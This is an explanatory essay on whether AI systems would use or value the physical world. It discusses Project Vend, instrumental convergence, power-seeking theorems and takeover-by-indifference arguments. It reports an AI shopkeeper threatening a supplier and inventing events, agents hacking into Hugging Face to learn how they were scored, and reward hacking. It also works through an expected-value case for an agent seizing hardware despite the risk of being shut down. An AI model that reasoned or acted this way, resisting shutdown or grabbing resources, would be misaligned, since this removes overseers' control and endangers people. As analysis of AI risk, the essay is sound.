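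The agents also overlooked the burden their messages put on recipients. Mona often messaged baristas outside working hours, and Luna contacted its staff late at night and at weekends. An online account looks the same at midnight as at noon, so a system has to check the time and consider who might be asleep. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison objects that the suppliers and the police never agreed to take part, and that such experiments steal their time.

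### The shopkeeper in the blue blazer

During Project Vend, Claude made the opposite mistake and claimed a physical presence it didn't have. It had been told in its instructions that it was a digital agent and that people at Andon Labs could do physical tasks for it. On 31 March 2025, it described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claude threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

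The next morning Claude promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Anthropic's employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claude then tried to send many emails to the company's security team. Eventually it noticed that it was April Fool's Day and wrote notes about a meeting with security that never took place. In the notes, someone at the meeting told Claude that it had been made to believe it was human as a joke. It then went back to running the shop.

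Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. The instructions might have contributed, since they called the model the owner of the machine and gave it a "home office" with a street address, as a human shopkeeper might have. A model trained on human writing could easily continue that story by describing itself signing a contract and wearing a blazer.

Working through text would have made the mistake harder for Claude to catch. A person who promises to deliver a drink finds out whether she can when she tries, but Claude could write the promise and get no sign that anything was wrong until a customer objected. Its false memories were text, like its real records, so it couldn't tell them apart by how they felt.

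The shop did better in its second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, ran it with better tools. For example, the agent could always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

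The agent could still fail at physical problems. When an employee reported that several people were taking things from the fridge without paying, the agent proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A shopkeeper on the spot might have moved the fridge or watched it, but the agent used the means it had, which were messages and money.

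### Real and simulated settings

In the first phase, the shop's customers, fridge and snacks were real, but its email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the part of the wholesalers without telling Claude. Andon Labs had earlier built Vending-Bench, a test in which models run an entirely simulated vending-machine business. An order for 30 cans could look the same to a model in both settings.

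If a model has seen many more simulations than real jobs, it has some reason to suspect that the next job is a simulation. Suppose nine in ten of the shops a model has dealt with were simulated. It then notices a detail that is three times as likely in a real shop, such as a supplier's confused reply. The odds of a simulation fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so the model should still think there is a 75% chance that this shop is simulated.

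A system that believes a shop is probably pretend shouldn't necessarily act on that belief. If there is a 25% chance that the shop is real, and a careless decision would cost a real customer $100, the expected cost is $25. Spending $1 to check is worthwhile for a system that cares about real customers. Treating a real shop as pretend can hurt someone, which is worse than wasting a little effort on a pretend one.

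Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said during some safety tests that it thought it was being tested. It was right, but the same suspicion could mislead a model doing real work. Anthropic's 2026 disclosure indicates that one of its models, at least in its written reasoning, mistook real organisations for part of an exercise.

A system that makes this mistake may represent people and computers accurately, attend to them and even care about them. It could still harm them because it thinks they are fictional, much as a kind person will shoot characters in a video game. More knowledge of physical objects wouldn't help, since a good simulation contains the same objects. The system needs evidence about whether its actions affect the real world, and a reason to be careful when it isn't sure.

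### Does an agent need a place in the world?

So far, an AI that exists only online has seemed capable but prone to certain mistakes. The essayist Venkatesh Rao goes further in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, arguing that AIs without a place in a world can't be the kind of agent people fear.

Rao starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that there is something it is like to be a bat. He thinks that words such as "intelligence" and "intention", as people who fear AI use them, make sense only for an entity with an experience of its own. On this view, anyone who talks about a superintelligent AI assumes that there is something it is like to be that AI. Rao is willing to suppose that a computer could have such experience, but he thinks the experience would have to come from somewhere.

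Being situated and being embodied could both help to produce it. A situated being has a particular position in space and time and a boundary between itself and everything else. An embodied being, in Rao's sense, is made of matter that it cares about and may try to protect or enlarge. A baby is both, and what it sees is well organized, since nearby things are solid and within reach, distant hills look flat, and the view changes predictably when the baby moves. The baby can gradually work out which parts of its experience belong to itself and which belong to the world.

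Rao argues that text and images collected from the internet have no such structure. He calls them a "junk-heap" of recorded sensations, which aren't about the world in the way a baby's view of a room is. A model trained on them might at best have something like a dream, with some sense of time but no distance, matter or body. It could still be dangerous, as a deeply confused person can be, but he doesn't think it could become a superhuman agent.

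The recordings are more orderly than Rao suggests. A tourist's photograph, an engineer's report and a news article about the same bridge agree on many points because they all record the same real object. Representing the bridge would help a model predict all three, even if the model has never observed a bridge directly. The internet also carries live readings from webcams, satellites and seismographs, and an AI could follow thousands of them at once. Rao could answer that scattered readings don't add up to a point of view, but that objection is about experience, and an agent may not need a point of view to plan well.

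Critics also reply that if a powerful agent does need a body, people can give it one. The need for a body would then delay the danger at most. Rao himself says that training an AI in a robot is a much more promising way to produce the experience he has in mind. A commenter on his essay asks whether he thinks that nobody will ever build such an AI, that it wouldn't want to harm people, or that it couldn't. The essay puts the chance that such an AI would become a special danger at about the same as the chance of finding out that ghosts are real, but offers little argument for this estimate.

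Rao's own examples weaken the requirement further. He allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It had no body, and its only surroundings were a board that responded to its moves. If that is enough, an agent that learns by running code and seeing what happens might qualify too. Rao was writing about GPT-3, which only predicted text, and DALL-E 2, which produced pictures, so his argument applies less well to agents that learn by acting.

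Dangerous behavior also may not require consciousness. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so whether or not they were conscious.

### Does caring require a vulnerable body?

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that agents could come to care about others because they have bodies that can be damaged and die. If this is right, a system that works only through the internet would lack an important source of concern for the physical world.

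Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent vulnerable if events around it can damage its senses, its decision-making or its ability to act, in ways that make it more likely to fail permanently. It is mortal if it can end up in a state from which it can't recover. Such an agent has to keep itself going, and the best way to do so over a long period is to keep many options open. Other agents can add to those options or take them away, so it benefits from helping partners who will still be useful later. The researchers think that an agent could come to treat reliable partners almost as parts of itself, and that this could grow into care.

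By the same argument, an agent with a body has a reason to look after its environment because it depends on it, whereas a disembodied intelligence working on abstractions has no comparable stake in the hardware it runs on.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested part of this in simulation, using agents that each had to keep their own internal condition healthy. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's condition. In another, the partner's distress also worsened the agent's own condition. Across three simple environments, agents helped each other only in the second version.

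Christov-Moore and colleagues regard a result of this kind as the most direct support for their view of care. But the agents were vulnerable in both versions of the experiment, and in the first they didn't help even though they could see that their partner was in trouble. They helped in the second because the researchers had programmed a link between one agent's condition and the other's. None of the agents had a physical body. The experiment suggests that developers could make a system help others by tying its goals to their welfare, but it gives no reason to think that a body would create that tie by itself.

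Christov-Moore and colleagues cite another experiment that supports the same conclusion. An agent that tried to keep as many future actions open as possible gave up some of its own freedom to let a simulated pet move around. It did this when the pet's situation was included in the possibilities the agent was trying to keep open.

Alex Kiefer, one of Christov-Moore's co-authors, would probably say that the simulated agents didn't really care about anything. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues that real desires require a living system or something very like one. A digital computer suppresses small physical fluctuations so that it can follow its code exactly, and the same program can run on another machine. In a living thing, such fluctuations help to produce its actions, and whatever resembles software dies with the body. On this view, training could not make an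 ordinary language model value anything, whether physical, like a forest, or abstract, like a proof.

As evidence, Kiefer points to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera so that it sees no mess. But a goal that refers only to the system's inputs would produce the same behavior, as Ring and Orseau's delusion box shows, so reward hacking doesn't favor Kiefer's explanation. His view also doesn't settle how a system will act. A program that reliably protected forests would benefit them even if it had no desires in Kiefer's sense.

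People are a harder test for the embodiment argument. Everyone has a vulnerable body and has depended on others, yet people have often been cruel to strangers and careless with rivers. A body gives an agent reasons to protect itself and whatever it relies on, but may not give it reasons to protect much else. For example, an AI that could die without electricity might look after a power station carefully but ignore the river that cools the station until low water threatened the power supply.

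Giving an AI something to lose also carries an obvious risk, which Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge: an agent that wants to stay alive might resist being corrected or shut down. They think that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares people's priorities. That depends on how many of those priorities it shares. A machine that needs chips and cooling has little use for clean air or farmland, and it would need people only as long as it relied on them to keep it running.

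## Would a system that does not value the physical world still use it?

A program that calculates digits of pi needs electricity. If its goal is to produce more digits than its computer can, it also has a reason to look for more computers, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake.

The instrumental convergence thesis applies the same reasoning to AI in general. Under this thesis, agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that any sufficiently advanced AI would have such tendencies unless its designers deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in 2012, arguing that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals because these improve their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide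 range of situations. He lists survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

Unlike an animal, a program can survive by copying itself to another machine. Bostrom points out that it may therefore have little reason to protect any particular machine. The pi calculator could let its first computer be scrapped once a copy was running elsewhere.

Bostrom includes keeping the same final goals on his list because of the finality argument, which Totschnig disputes. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* also argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

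### Chips, power and cooling

In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no digital realm exists apart from the machines that run it. They note that humans evolved above ground and have no special feelings about what lies a hundred metres down, but dug enormous pits anyway because they wanted things made of metal. Farmers also make silage, which people don't eat, to feed cattle. An AI that cared only about the digital realm could likewise use matter and energy to build more computers and cool them.

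A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, about as much as 80,000 American homes. The largest ones built for AI draw several times that. Nearly all of this energy becomes heat, which the operators have to remove.

The mining comparison shows that an agent can use something without valuing it, but it doesn't show how much the agent will use. People have never mined most of the Earth's crust because digging it up would cost more than it was worth.

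People often gather more than they need in order to gain status or attract partners. Bostrom argues that an AI without those motives could still have uses for more resources, so we have no good reason to expect it to settle for one modest computer and a virtual reality to live in. With advanced enough technology, it could turn almost any matter and energy into something useful, such as faster processors, backups or defences. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use resources from elsewhere to protect the planet and calculate better ways of running it.

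Collecting physical resources could also take an AI very little effort. Bostrom imagines a probe that travels to another star system and builds copies of itself, which travel further and do the same. After building one successful probe, an AI could gradually collect resources from much of the observable universe, so even a small benefit might justify the effort.

This reply depends on technology that nobody has. Bostrom accepts that acquiring more resources may be uneconomical for agents without that technology, or for agents competing with others as powerful as themselves. A human-level AI would be in this position today. It would have to rent, buy or steal more hardware from people who were already using it or wanted to.

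### When more hardware is worth the risk

Suppose an agent wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and has T days to do it. It can try to get ten times as much hardware, but this takes 100 days, during which it calculates nothing. The attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, someone switches the agent off for good.

Counting output in days of work on the original hardware, and assuming that every digit takes the same effort, the agent gets T if it doesn't try. If it tries, it can expect 10p(T − 100). Trying is therefore worthwhile if

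10p(T − 100) > T,

or, when T is more than 100,

p > T / (10(T − 100)).

| Days available | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 105 | Never worthwhile |
| 120 | Above 60% |
| 200 | Above 20% |
| 1,000 | Above 11% |
| 10,000 | Above 10% |

If the agent has less than about 111 days, it shouldn't try even if success is certain, because it wouldn't have enough time left to make up for the 100 days it lost. With more time, the chance of success it needs falls towards 10% but never reaches it.

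The penalty for failure also matters. If a failed attempt only wasted the 100 days, an agent with 1,000 days could expect 900 + 8,100p days from trying, so it would need only about a 1.2% chance of success, compared with 11% when failure is fatal. An AI that expects no penalty if people catch it taking hardware has much less reason to hold back.

The agent in this example maximizes the expected number of digits, which can lead to very reckless behavior. Suppose it has 1,000 days and can repeat the attempt, with a 50% chance of success each time, and each success multiplies its hardware by ten. By the same formula, it should keep trying until it has fewer than 125 days left, which means nine attempts. It has only a 1 in 512 chance of surviving all nine, but the output in that case would be large enough to outweigh the losses in the other 511. Someone hired to calculate pi wouldn't work like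 this, and an AI trained to finish jobs reliably might not either. The thesis's predictions are strongest for agents that always choose the plan with the highest expected result.

An agent with a purely abstract goal wouldn't need to make this calculation at all.

### Goals that are soon satisfied

If the agent wants only the first million digits of pi, an ordinary computer can compute them in seconds. Getting ten times the hardware would take far longer than computing the digits.

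Bostrom replies that even a limited goal can lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. He imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely sure that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. It could check again, then gather resources for a better check. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as nothing else had a higher expected value.

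Bostrom adds the condition that acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent. For example, the agent should not look for a better measuring device if doing so is more likely to lead someone to take the paperclips away than the count is to be wrong.

The risk of being switched off might not stop the agent from checking its work, though. Once it has finished its paperclips, it loses almost nothing if someone switches it off, so even a tiny benefit from checking could outweigh that risk. Its behavior would depend on small details of its design. For example, a designer could give every plan a small penalty for effort, or let the agent stop once it was 99.9% sure. Dennis's point that many AI systems accept a good enough result also applies here.

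A tiny increase in certainty also may not give an agent a reason to act. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If any increase in the probability of success counts, the 32-paperclip agent always has a reason to check again, but it may not if promoting a goal requires more than that.

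Bostrom's reply is therefore a warning about how designers write limited goals, not proof that such goals are useless. Unlimited goals are more worrying, and people often set them, for example when they aim to make as much money as possible.

### Counting the outcomes

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals would lead an agent to seek power. The best-known theorem is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). They imagine an agent that always takes the best action for its goal, and ask which actions would be best for most goals.

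In a simple example, an agent has two buttons. One leads to outcome A, and the other lets the agent choose between outcomes B, C and D. If the agent's goal ranks the four outcomes at random, without ties, each outcome is equally likely to be ranked first. The second button is therefore best for 18 of the 24 possible rankings, or 75%.

The theorem extends this to larger environments. Suppose one action's long-run outcomes can be relabelled to match some of the outcomes of a second action, which has more of them. Turner and colleagues prove that if any assignment of rewards is shuffled in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals favour the second action as favour the first.

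Being switched off usually counts as a single outcome that leads to no others, so avoiding it is best under most of the shuffled goals. In *Pac-Man*, for example, a player caught by a ghost can only stay on the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most random goals, even though few of them relate to the game's actual score.

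This explains why Turner and colleagues connect having options with power. They define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals and leaving out the reward for the position itself. If each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with one outcome gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose the best of three gets 3/4.

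The shutdown result applies to agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cared only about its next step would have no reason to value later options. The original theorem also assumes that agents make perfect decisions, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to many imperfect ways of choosing, as long as changing the agent's goal can redirect it towards different outcomes.

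Neither version proves that an AI would take resources from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that look far enough ahead would tend to do so.

### Outcomes that differ only physically

The odds can change if the agent's goal is purely digital. Suppose the first button switches the agent off, leaving an empty folder. The second lets it move to a data centre in Iceland, Norway or Texas, each of which would produce the same files. An agent that cares only about files is choosing between two results, an empty folder and a full one. A random digital goal is as likely to favour one as the other, so the chance that it favours moving falls from 75% to 50%.

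This doesn't contradict the theorem, which also counts goals that rank Iceland above Norway. Those goals are about places as well as files, so we should leave them out of the count if we know that a goal is purely digital.

Physical differences matter again once they affect the files. For example, the Icelandic centre might run for ten years without a fault, the Norwegian one might be faster but close after five, and the Texan one might lose half its data in a power cut. The agent would then have four different digital results to choose from, and the odds would return to 75%.

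Over a long enough period, differences in electricity, hardware and maintenance would probably affect most digital goals, but physical details such as the view from the data centre probably wouldn't. Counting outcomes therefore gives a digital agent a reason to pay attention to whatever affects its computing, but not to the rest of the physical world.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses a similar problem to criticize the theorem. He imagines adding a place called Dreamland, which agents can enter but never leave. It contains a huge number of states, each with a harmless activity such as counting sheep. Because Dreamland has so many outcomes, the theorem implies that most goals would favour going there.

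If this is right, Thorstad argues, designers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. A critic might reply that an intelligent agent would see all the sheep-counting as roughly the same and wouldn't be tempted. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it means that we can't predict an agent's behavior by counting states without also knowing which differences matter to it.

### From a useful means to a likely action

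An agent might not seek power even if power would help it reach its goals. Thorstad gives the example that robbing a bank would help him get many things he wants, but he wouldn't do it even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to agents to what they are likely to do. To predict a catastrophe, one also has to show that agents would seek power to an extreme degree.

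He makes a similar objection to shuffling goals. Suppose he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers produces a goal that favours robbery, but this doesn't show that he could easily have grown up to be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder as options would create many more shuffled goals that favour crime, but it wouldn't make him more likely to commit a crime. He thinks an AI that is good at learning values, and whose training is reasonably well chosen, could be just as unlikely to end up with the shuffled values.

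This is a strong objection to treating every shuffled goal as equally likely. It is less reassuring about training, which can change an AI's values more easily than Thorstad's example suggests. Emergent misalignment is an example, though the change it produces isn't a random shuffle. To know which goals are likely, researchers need to study how training produces them.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and reaches a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's: rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their current desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering people could remove options because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. A digital agent might leave less to chance by getting a backup generator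 rather than by taking control of the world's electricity.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the thesis. By his definition, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it has all the same options and some extra ones. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the position with more power. Surviving normally gives an agent more power than being destroyed, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which leads to roughly the same future as its destruction, or it can act.

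Many real positions can't be ranked in this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent has to choose between two kinds of power:

- It can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3.
- It can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

An agent that is happy with every outcome except one will prefer the power to rule that one out, because raising the probability of a good outcome would still leave a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that wants only one outcome will prefer the power to raise that outcome's probability, because this gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose, so we have to know something about their goals.

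He thinks the thesis is more useful for predicting what an AI will do if it has a good chance of getting almost total control. Being able to bring about nearly any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants, unless it expects to do very well without that ability or would have to give up a lot to get it. The thesis is less informative about an AI in a world like today's, where even the most powerful actors face rivals and seeking power is risky.

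These criticisms still allow a more limited claim, that an agent has a reason to use the physical world when trying to do so would help it reach its goal more than hinder it. This is likely when the agent wants a lot of computing over a long period and can get it with little effort. It is much less likely when the job is short, the agent already has what it needs, or it won't break certain rules.

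Even an AI system with a narrow digital goal can do damage. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how they were scored, didn't need to be interested in the company or plan to control the world.

### What indifference could mean for people

In *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could destroy humanity out of indifference, without hating anyone, because people and the things they depend on would be in the way of almost anything it wanted. They expect it to have at least some goals that it could always pursue further with more resources.

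The living things on Earth contain energy that an AI could use. By one very rough estimate, burning everything alive on a square metre of land would release about as much energy as sunlight delivers to it in ten days. That would make living things a modest source of fuel, but an AI that valued neither living things nor sunlight could use both, as long as each provided more energy than it took to collect.

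The AI could kill people without burning anything. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors to power its computers, the Earth would freeze. People have similarly destroyed anthills while building roads, without having anything against ants.

Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason, which doesn't depend on how much energy the Earth contains. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first for resources or try to destroy it. The first AI would therefore want to stop them.

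It might be able to do this without killing anyone, for example by controlling the factories that make advanced chips. Supporters of the argument reply that killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone forever. They may be right, but that depends on how hard each would be, and nobody has attempted either. An AI powerful enough to take the sun apart might find it easy to watch a few factories.

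### Dependence on people

An AI that wants to keep running has a strong reason not to kill the people who keep it running. People make the chips, repair the power lines and replace broken cooling pumps. Luna, the AI shopkeeper, needed someone to unlock the door. If everyone died, the pi calculator would stop when its backup power ran out.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI would first try to become independent. It would want power and factories that could operate without people, and it would avoid alarming anyone until it had them. On this view, the AI would wait because it still needed people, but needing them would not make it value them.

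How much protection this provides depends on how long the AI needs people. Making advanced computers takes mines, chemical plants, specialized machines and many thousands of skilled workers. An AI would have to replace enough of these to repair its own equipment and eventually make more. People could notice and interfere while it was trying, which would reduce its chance of success, as a lower p does in the pi example. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a superintelligence that can overcome these obstacles. A human-level AI might find it much cheaper to keep buying electricity from people than to replace the industries it depends on.

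An AI's dependence on people also wouldn't guarantee that they lived well. An AI that needed power engineers would have a reason to keep enough of them working, but it might not care about the people it didn't need. When cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell sharply. People kept many of the remaining horses because they liked them.

### The cost of sparing people

Less than a billionth of the sun's light reaches the Earth. An AI that had captured the rest would therefore lose very little energy by leaving the Earth its sunlight. It might do this if it cared about people even slightly.

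A completely indifferent AI wouldn't leave any resources for people, because it would have no reason to give up even a tiny amount. But an AI trained on human writing might care about people to some extent, along with many other things. If it captured all the sun's energy and gave people a billionth of it, they would have about twice as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun now.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (from If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's care for humans would have to take exactly the right form to protect them. An AI that preserved people might still change them to suit its other preferences, just as people who love nature might still remove its most painful parasites. An AI that wanted to give people what they wanted might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. It might also count almost all animals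 as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous.

These examples show that a little care wouldn't guarantee a good future. They are less convincing as a case for extinction, since people survive in some of them, though not always in a form or a world they would choose. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer them as predictions, and they think an AI probably wouldn't develop such a preference.

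An AI could also want power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which often seek power but don't necessarily try to wipe out every rival. One reason is that a state may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. States also face retaliation and benefit from trade, so the comparison works best for an AI that isn't far more powerful than everyone else.

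The argument from indifference is weakest for AIs with short-term or limited goals. A system that has a week to check a set of accounts has no use for solar collectors that would take years to build. Training AIs to refuse dangerous actions, as Carlsmith proposes, would add another barrier, and a service made of many narrow programs might have no overall goal. But the argument still applies if just one sufficiently powerful AI has an open-ended goal and no such restraint. Having many harmless AIs wouldn't help unless they, or the people using them, could stop that one from taking over.

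### Material needs without a matching goal

Some writers on AI risk argue that machines could make the Earth uninhabitable whatever goals they had. They start from the fact that chips, cables and pumps eventually fail, so an AI that no longer depended on people would have to produce replacements. In their view, the AI would consist of a changing set of parts, along with the mines and factories that made them.

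Small differences between parts could affect how often the system copied or replaced them. Parts would become more common if they happened to change their surroundings in ways that led to more parts like them. Over time, the surroundings would come to suit the machines. Hardware and human bodies need different conditions, so the writers conclude that people would die out. One estimate is that this would take less than 500 years.

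One objection is that an intelligent system would notice harmful changes and correct them. Supporters reply that it could correct only the changes it detected, so the ones it missed would survive and spread, like viruses that escape the immune system.

The comparison fits self-copying software better than hardware. Natural selection requires things to pass their differences on to their copies. A chip doesn't produce other chips, and a factory can compare its design with a stored original before building the next factory. Errors could still slip through, but checking against the original each time would stop many of them from accumulating.

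A difference in needs also isn't enough to show that people would die. Electronics can work at a wider range of temperatures and pressures than a human body can, but they can also work in conditions where people can live. Someone would have to identify changes that would help the machines and make the Earth unlivable, and explain why the machines' goals couldn't prevent those changes. An estimate of 500 years is hard to take seriously without those details.

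Still, the argument raises a possibility that the instrumental convergence thesis leaves out. A group of machines could change the physical world without any of them planning to, because the machines whose side effects helped maintain and reproduce them would be the ones that survived. Even an AI with a purely abstract goal could be part of that process if its hardware repaired and replaced itself. Today, people decide which machines to build and replace, so machines spread mainly because people find them useful.
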